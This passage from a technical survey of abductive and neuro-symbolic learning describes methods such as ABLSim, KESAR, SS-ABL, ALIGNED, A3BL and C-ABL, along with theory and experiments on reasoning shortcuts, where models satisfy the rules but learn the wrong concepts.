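A short equation may contain no repeated symbol, so ABLSim compares images across several equations at once. It adds equations to the group one at a time and keeps only the best few hundred combinations of labels at each step. The final score also gives a small weight to the network's confidence.

ABLSim helped most when the images were hard to recognise. On arithmetic formulas with photographs in place of digits, it labelled 88.4% of images correctly. NGS, a similar method that relies on the network's confidence, reached 66.0% after tuning, and DeepProbLog 15.2%. With pairs of ordinary handwritten digits, the three were much closer, at 98.8%, 98.5% and 96.5%.

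ABLSim chooses better among the candidates, but it has to generate them first, so a very large candidate set still takes a lot of computation. Large candidate sets also make training unstable, a problem that Hu and colleagues address in *Curriculum Abductive Learning*.

### Manuscripts and court records

*ABLkit* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Python toolkit for building such systems. The user supplies data, an ordinary machine learning model and a knowledge base written either as a Python function or in Prolog. In the example of adding handwritten digits on the project's code page (AbductiveLearning, *ABLkit*), the rule is a single line that returns the sum, and the toolkit works backwards from the known total to possible digits.

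The applications described below are research tests on stored data. None of the papers reports that an archive, a court or a laboratory has put the system to use.

The manuscript project, *Knowledge-Enhanced Historical Document Segmentation and Recognition*, deals with old Chinese books and handwritten documents. Its harder collection has 2,000 page images with more than 15,000 kinds of character, many of them on stained or distorted pages. The labels give the position and text of each line but don't mark the individual characters. The system, KESAR, therefore has to work out where each character begins and ends, using three rules:

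- Chinese characters are roughly square.
- Characters in the same line have similar sizes and proportions.
- A vertical line of text has no characters side by side.

KESAR's first network draws a box around each character. If the boxes break the rules, the system merges those that lie side by side and resizes irregular ones to match the average of the others in the line. The network then trains on the corrected boxes. Searching for the best possible set of boxes would take too long, so KESAR uses this fixed procedure. It is fast, but a different kind of document would need a new one.

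A second network recognises the characters. It may misread some of them, and the first network may have missed others, so the system has to match the images to the known text of the line. If the text is ABC and the network reads AXC, the system labels the middle image B. The second network then helps correct the first by checking whether a box contains a whole character.

On the harder collection, CRAFT, the underlying network for finding characters, had an F-measure of 87.5% without the rules and 93.5% with them. The F-measure combines the share of detected text lines that are real with the share of real lines detected. Because the same network was tested with and without the rules, this comparison isolates their benefit better than most in the ABL literature. Letting the two networks train each other raised the score to 94.2%. In recognising the text, KESAR scored 0.875 out of 1 and the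 best rival 0.722. On a third collection, with neat and uniform pages, the rivals did as well or slightly better, so the rules seem to help mainly where the data are poor.

In 2020, Yu-Xuan Huang, Dai, Zhou and others introduced SS-ABL, which applies ABL to sentencing for theft. It uses 687 anonymised court records of thefts from 2017 and 2018. A language model, BERT, extracts the facts that affect the sentence from each judgment. The knowledge base contains articles of law written as logical rules, with numerical parameters that the system adjusts to predict the length of the sentence. Only some of the records have labels, and BERT learns from the others through the usual ABL loop.

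Huang and colleagues tested it again in their ABLSim paper, comparing it with tri-training, which also learns from unlabelled records but uses no legal rules. The first column of scores in the table shows the F1 score (another name for the F-measure) for the extracted facts. The second shows the average error in the predicted sentence, for which the paper gives no unit.

| Records with labels | Method | F1 for facts | Sentence error |
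|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | SS-ABL | 0.862 | 0.824 |
| 10% | Tri-training | 0.812 | 0.840 |
| 50% | SS-ABL | 0.865 | 0.788 |
| 50% | Tri-training | 0.861 | 0.810 |

The rules clearly improved fact extraction when few records were labelled, but this advantage almost disappeared when half were labelled. In both cases, the rules improved the predicted sentence by only about 2% to 3%. When the researchers removed some of the rules, SS-ABL's F1 score with 10% of the records labelled fell to 0.833, while ABLSim still scored 0.851. Using the similarity between records can therefore partly make up for an incomplete knowledge base.

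### When the knowledge base itself is wrong

The legal experiment weakened the knowledge base by leaving out rules. In biology, some recorded rules may also be false. Xiang and Ai (2025), in *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction*, apply ABL to experiments that switch a gene off or boost its activity. Their system, ALIGNED, predicts whether every other gene's activity will rise, fall or stay about the same.

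The knowledge base is a map of which genes activate or inhibit which others, and the system follows chains through it. For example, if gene A inhibits B and B inhibits C, then A indirectly activates C, and switching A off should lower C. Xiang and Ai compared several such maps with experimental data. Between 42% and 71% of the relationships in the data were missing from the maps, and at least 14% directly contradicted them. The standard ABL loop would treat the maps as correct and train the network on their errors.

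ALIGNED therefore adds an adaptor, which decides for each gene whether to use the network's prediction or the map's. Like the reflection layer in ABL-Refl, it learns by REINFORCE. Its training favours the map for well-studied genes whose entries agree with the data, and limits how often the adaptor can rely on the map overall. The network then trains on the combined predictions.

In a separate step, ALIGNED revises the map to fit those predictions, penalizing each change so that most entries stay the same. This step requires gradients, so ALIGNED replaces the yes-or-no logic with a smooth approximation. ABL's original designers had wanted to avoid such approximations, but an exact search over a map with more than 100,000 interactions would take a great deal of computation.

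To test the revision step, Xiang and Ai corrupted a map of 2,958 genes and 113,056 interactions by adding false interactions and deleting true ones. They then tried to restore it using artificial data generated from the original. Even with 40% corruption, the restored map had an F1 score above 0.7 against the original. This test is easier than working with real biological data, because the artificial data came from the map the system had to recover.

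They also ran the full system on the bacterium *E. coli*, using a few hundred samples. They scored its predictions for agreement with experimental data and with the map, each on a scale with a maximum of 1. The network alone scored 0.377 on the data and 0.361 on the map. After two rounds of combining predictions and revising the map, the scores rose to 0.388 and 0.535.

The large rise in the second score is weaker evidence that the knowledge helped than the small gain on the data, which was measured on gene changes that the system had not seen in training. The first revision of the map raised the second score from 0.371 to 0.452, while the score on the data stayed the same. The predictions had evidently not changed, so the revision had made the map agree better with them. The system may have corrected real errors in the map, or it may only have fitted the map to its own predictions.

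As a check, Xiang and Ai replaced the map with a random one on a larger data set from human cells, and agreement with the data rose from 0.510 to 0.561. They explain that the adaptor learns to ignore a meaningless map and relies on the network instead. If so, the adaptor does protect the system from useless rules, but on this data set the real map made the predictions less accurate. It also made them agree better with known biology, with a score of 0.417 when compared with the real map, while predictions made with the random map scored 0.319 on the same comparison.

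## When the rules are satisfied but the learned concepts are wrong

ALIGNED must handle false rules, but training can also go wrong when every rule is true. In a reasoning shortcut, the perception model satisfies the whole knowledge base and gets every target label right while assigning the wrong concept labels to the images.

### Swapping 0 and 1

Suppose the training data are pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, and the target label is their exclusive-or, which is 0 when the digits match and 1 when they differ. A model that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 makes no mistakes on the target labels:

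| True digits | Target label | Swapped reading | Exclusive-or of the swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All of its concept labels are wrong, and more data of the same kind cannot reveal the error.

Ordinary addition rules out the swap, because two 0s add up to 0, but reading them as 1s gives 2. He and Li (2025) point out in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that the other digits can be worked out starting from this example. Once the model recognises a 0, the example 0 + 1 = 1 identifies the 1, and so on through the digits.

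Whether a system learns the right concepts depends on the training examples as well as the rule. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) consider a system that must learn the digits 0 to 3 from only two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Even if each kind of image must get a different digit, eight assignments satisfy both sums. Labelling the images of 1 would also determine 2, but 0 and 3 could still be swapped.

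Another of their tasks has the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These determine all five digits if each kind of image gets its own label. If two kinds may share a label, the model can label images of 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6.

Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that lists every assignment the constraints allow and, if it finds more than one, adds constraints until only the intended one is left. They prove that checking whether the intended assignment is the only one allowed is coNP-complete. A shortcut is therefore easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exist.

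Shortcuts affect neuro-symbolic methods generally. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes them as unintended optima of the training objective, so minimising the objective further does not remove them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model can confuse the two and still stop at the right times. If a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road, the same model may drive into a pedestrian it has labelled as a red light.

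Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the coverage of the training data, the range of functions the network can learn, and the loss function. They conclude that switching to a different neuro-symbolic architecture is not enough to prevent shortcuts.

### How a wrong guess becomes training data

ABL can go wrong even when the examples together single out the right concepts, because it usually corrects each example separately. For example, the sum 13 + 73 = 86 from Hu and colleagues, shown as four images, has the 87 candidates mentioned earlier because the first number could be anything from 0 to 86. The maximum is 10 candidates for two one-digit numbers and grows tenfold with each digit added to both numbers, reaching 10,000 for four-digit numbers.

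If the system could establish that the second and fourth images show the same digit, that digit would have to be 3 or 8, and only 17 candidates would remain. An untrained network can't reliably recognize that the two images match. The system may settle on 03 + 83 and then train the network on an image of a 1 labelled 0 and an image of a 7 labelled 8, which strengthens both errors.

### Weighting every candidate

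He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguity-Aware Abductive Learning*, introduced the weighted version of ABL mentioned earlier and called it A3BL. With S again standing for the candidate set and *p*(*z*) for the product of the model's probabilities for the labels in *z*, each candidate gets the weight

*w*(*z*) = *p*(*z*) / Σ *p*(*c*), summed over all *c* in S

For each image and each possible label, A3BL adds up the weights of the candidates that assign that label to the image. It then trains the network on the resulting probabilities.

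Suppose two digits add up to 2. The candidates are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The model gives the first image a 30% chance of being 0, 50% of being 1 and 20% of being 2. It gives each of these digits a 20% chance for the second image. The products are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Ordinary ABL would train on (1, 1) as if it were certain. If the correct pair is (0, 2), A3BL still gives it a weight of 0.3, and training on other examples can raise that weight later.

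This is a form of expectation maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some of its variables are unobserved. The expectation step computes the weights, and the maximisation step trains the network on them. The link to semantic loss mentioned earlier follows from ordinary calculus. Semantic loss is −log Σ *p*(*z*) over the candidate set, and

∇ log Σ *p*(*z*) = Σ *w*(*z*) ∇ log *p*(*z*)

The right-hand side is the direction in which the network's parameters move when it trains on the weighted labels with the label weights held fixed. A3BL with exact weights therefore gives the network the same training signal as semantic loss, so the network can learn the same shortcuts.

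In *EM-NeSy*, Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) prove this equivalence for probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems in general and use it to speed up training. On sums of two 15-digit numbers, their method trained in 1.95 minutes, compared with 7.93 minutes when gradients also passed through the reasoning. Accuracy was about the same, at 74.9% and 72.8%. When they trained on only the most probable assignment, average accuracy fell to 30.4% and varied greatly between runs. They say their method differs from ABL because ABL's reasoning is deterministic. This is true of the original version, but A3BL computes the same weights as their method.

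He and colleagues tested A3BL on sums of two-digit numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs standing for the digits. A3BL averaged 76.1% accuracy over five runs. ABL averaged 62.9% when it selected candidates by the model's confidence, and 20.7% when it selected the one with the fewest changes. The confidence-based version had a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, which suggests that some runs trained well and others failed. In the worst run the researchers examined, the network labelled 74% of the 0s as 2s and 56% of the 2s as 0s. A3BL needs little extra time per round, but becomes impractical when the candidate set is too large to list.

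### Introducing the rules in stages

Curriculum Abductive Learning (C-ABL), the method of Hu and colleagues, makes the candidate set smaller by starting with only part of the knowledge base. It works as follows:

1. For each concept label, group the rules that mention it with the other rules needed to reach a target label.
2. Order the groups so that rules come after the ones they depend on.
3. Train on the first group, using only examples whose concept labels it covers.
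4. Add the next group once the model recognises every current label better than random guessing would.

For example, if the first stage covers only the digits 0 and 1, there are 4 candidate pairs of two-digit numbers that add up to 11, instead of 12.

The table shows results on addition with photographs as digits. The hexadecimal version has 16 digits instead of 10.

| Method | Decimal, 1 digit | Decimal, 4 digits | Hexadecimal, 1 digit | Hexadecimal, 3 digits | Training time, decimal, 4 digits (minutes) |
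|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 70.05% | 73.05% | 60.87% | 64.14% | 253.6 |
| A3BL | 72.06% | 73.28% | 22.45% | 65.81% | 291.2 |
| C-ABL | 71.77% | 76.30% | 63.02% | 66.67% | 132.6 |

On four-digit sums, C-ABL gained about three percentage points and halved the training time. A3BL had a large lead over ABL in its own paper, but that lead nearly disappears here, and in one column A3BL does far worse than ABL. The two papers used different networks and training lengths, so the benefit of weighting may depend heavily on the set-up.

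C-ABL's gain was larger in a chess task, where the target label indicates only whether any piece attacks another. C-ABL reached 86.79% accuracy, against 74.96% for A3BL and 73.75% for ABL, and converged in 2,553 iterations instead of 3,389 and 4,560. The researchers also tested C-ABL on the theft judgments described earlier. With half the records available for pre-training, it raised the F1 score for extracted facts from 0.910 to 0.920 and cut the average sentencing error from 0.773 to 0.722. With a tenth of the records, F1 rose from 0.895 to 0.904 and the sentencing error stayed at 0.762. Both F1 gains are within the spread between runs, but C-ABL needed roughly a quarter to a third less text to converge.

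The staged method seems to require more information than ordinary ABL. Selecting examples that contain only 0s and 1s requires some knowledge of their concept labels, and a sum alone often doesn't show whether an example qualifies. Measuring accuracy on each label also requires some true labels.

### What the theory guarantees

*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measures the severity of shortcuts by shortcut risk, which is the network's loss on the true concept labels minus its loss on the objective it trains on. A large value means that training appears to have gone well even though the network has learned the wrong concepts.

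In ABL, the risk depends on the distance function, which measures how far each candidate is from the model's predictions and so determines which one the system selects. If the chance of selecting any particular wrong candidate is at most κ, then

expected shortcut risk ≤ η² × (*C* − *D* − 1) × κ

*C* is the number of possible label assignments and *D* is the average number that the rules exclude, so the bracket is the average number of wrong assignments left. The constant η limits the network's confidence by capping its highest probability for an input at η times its lowest. The bound is zero if the rules leave only the correct assignment, or if the distance function never selects a wrong one.

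Yang and colleagues also prove that ABL's shortcut risk is no higher than that of methods such as semantic loss, even if ABL picks candidates at random. This doesn't show that ABL learns better concepts. For a given network, the loss on the true concepts is the same with either approach, and ABL's risk is lower because its training loss is higher.

Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They built six versions of the digit-addition task, ranging from one where the sums exclude most wrong readings (easiest) to one where the sums exclude few (hardest). They also used a driving data set with 21 concepts, such as whether a vehicle is ahead. The table shows accuracy on the concepts, except in the last column.

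| Method | Addition, easiest | Addition, hardest | Driving, concepts | Driving, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL, random choice | 82.24% | 31.62% | 76.96% | 75.17% |
| ABL, fewest changes | 80.64% | 19.48% | 76.94% | 75.31% |
| ABL, current model's confidence | 89.61% | 4.04% | 78.54% | 75.30% |
| ABL, separate pre-trained model | 98.63% | 98.57% | 85.13% | 74.03% |
| DeepProbLog | 22.85% | 2.75% | 57.74% | 69.00% |

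Selecting by the current model's confidence worked well on the easiest sums but gave 4% accuracy on the hardest, below the 10% expected from guessing. Using a separate pre-trained model solved the problem almost completely. However, the pre-training described in the theory uses labelled data, which ABL is meant to do without. In the driving task, this version had the best concepts but slightly less accurate target labels than the other ABL versions, so anyone choosing by target accuracy alone would have picked the wrong model.

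He and Li study when the concepts can be learned. They assume that the network already groups the images correctly, so that two images get the same label exactly when they show the same thing. The network then only has to learn which label belongs to which group, and each training example limits the possible assignments. The task is learnable with enough data if exactly one assignment satisfies all the examples, but no amount of data will help if several do.

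When several assignments fit, the average error with unlimited data is at most *d*/*L*, where *L* is the number of concepts and *d* is the number on which the assignments disagree. For exclusive-or, the bound is 2/2, so the error can reach 100%. For addition modulo 9, which keeps only the remainder after division by 9, a model can swap 0 and 9 but no other digits, so the bound is 2/10.

Two tasks that are unlearnable separately can become learnable together. Addition modulo 3 and addition modulo 4 together leave only the correct assignment, and He and Li confirmed in an experiment that a network trained on both could learn the digits. Combining addition modulo 2 with addition modulo 3 is not enough, because a model can still swap 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9.

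### How training settles on an explanation

A unique solution is useful only if training finds it. Gao and Jiang studied whether training does so in the weighted form of ABL. Their theorems assume that each concept has two possible values, that the network's image features stay fixed while its final layer learns, and that each update uses the whole training set and exact candidate weights.

When several explanations fit, the optimiser can determine which one the network learns. An update that corrects one image also changes the predictions for similar images, and optimisers differ in how they spread these changes. Gao and Jiang prove that this difference alone can lead networks with the same starting point, data and objective to learn different explanations.

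One experiment tested this with 24 photographs of birds and cats in groups of four, each group labelled with its number of cats. There were 9,216 ways to label the individual images that gave the correct counts. The researchers trained from each of 24 starting points with four versions of the optimiser. All 96 runs matched every count, but 93 mislabelled at least one image, and the four versions ended with four different sets of labels from every starting point.

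A choice can also become permanent. Consider two images whose exclusive-or is 1. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the first and second image show a 1, the probability of satisfying the rule is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, this probability is 0.74, and the model gives the reading (1, 0) a higher probability than (0, 1). For the model to switch to (0, 1), *a* would have to pass through 0.5, where the probability is 0.5 whatever *b* is. Sufficiently small updates never lower the probability, so training that starts from 0.74 cannot make the switch.

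The theorem extends this to whole training sets. If any two explanations differ in at least two labels, the current one is locked in once the predicted probability of satisfying all the constraints passes one half. In the bird and cat runs, Gao and Jiang switched the optimiser after this point in 288 trials, and no labels changed. The lock-in typically came about two thirds of the way through training.

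Training can go wrong even when only the true labels satisfy all the rules. Suppose the model sees pairs of images with their sums, as in the 0 and 1 example. Pairs of 0s and pairs of 1s rule out swapping the two labels. A mixed pair has the sum 1 either way, so if the model leans towards the swapped labels, mixed pairs push it further in that direction. This push can balance the opposing influence of the matching pairs, leaving the model at a stable point where its labels are wrong and break some of the rules.

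Gao and Jiang reproduced this failure with 256 photographs, each in one matching pair and eight mixed pairs. When the mixed pairs carried 98% of the weight in the loss, 25 of 96 runs reversed every label. When they carried 90%, all 96 runs found the right labels. Counting every pair equally would give the mixed pairs about 89% of the weight, so in this experiment the failure required a deliberate imbalance.

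The theorems don't cover ordinary training, in which the image features change too. For that case, Gao and Jiang trained whole networks on 1,024 photographs of birds and cats, again labelled only by the number of cats in each group of four. They used two common optimisers, SGD and Adam, from 32 starting points. The networks trained with Adam matched all the counts in every run, and those trained with SGD did so in 28. In each of those 28 cases, the two networks disagreed on the labels of some images, with a median of 90.

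The mistakes carried over to new photographs. A network trained on the true labels always did better than networks trained on counts that began from the same starting point. For each additional 1% of training photographs that a count-trained network had mislabelled, its accuracy on new photographs fell about one percentage point further behind that of the network trained on true labels.
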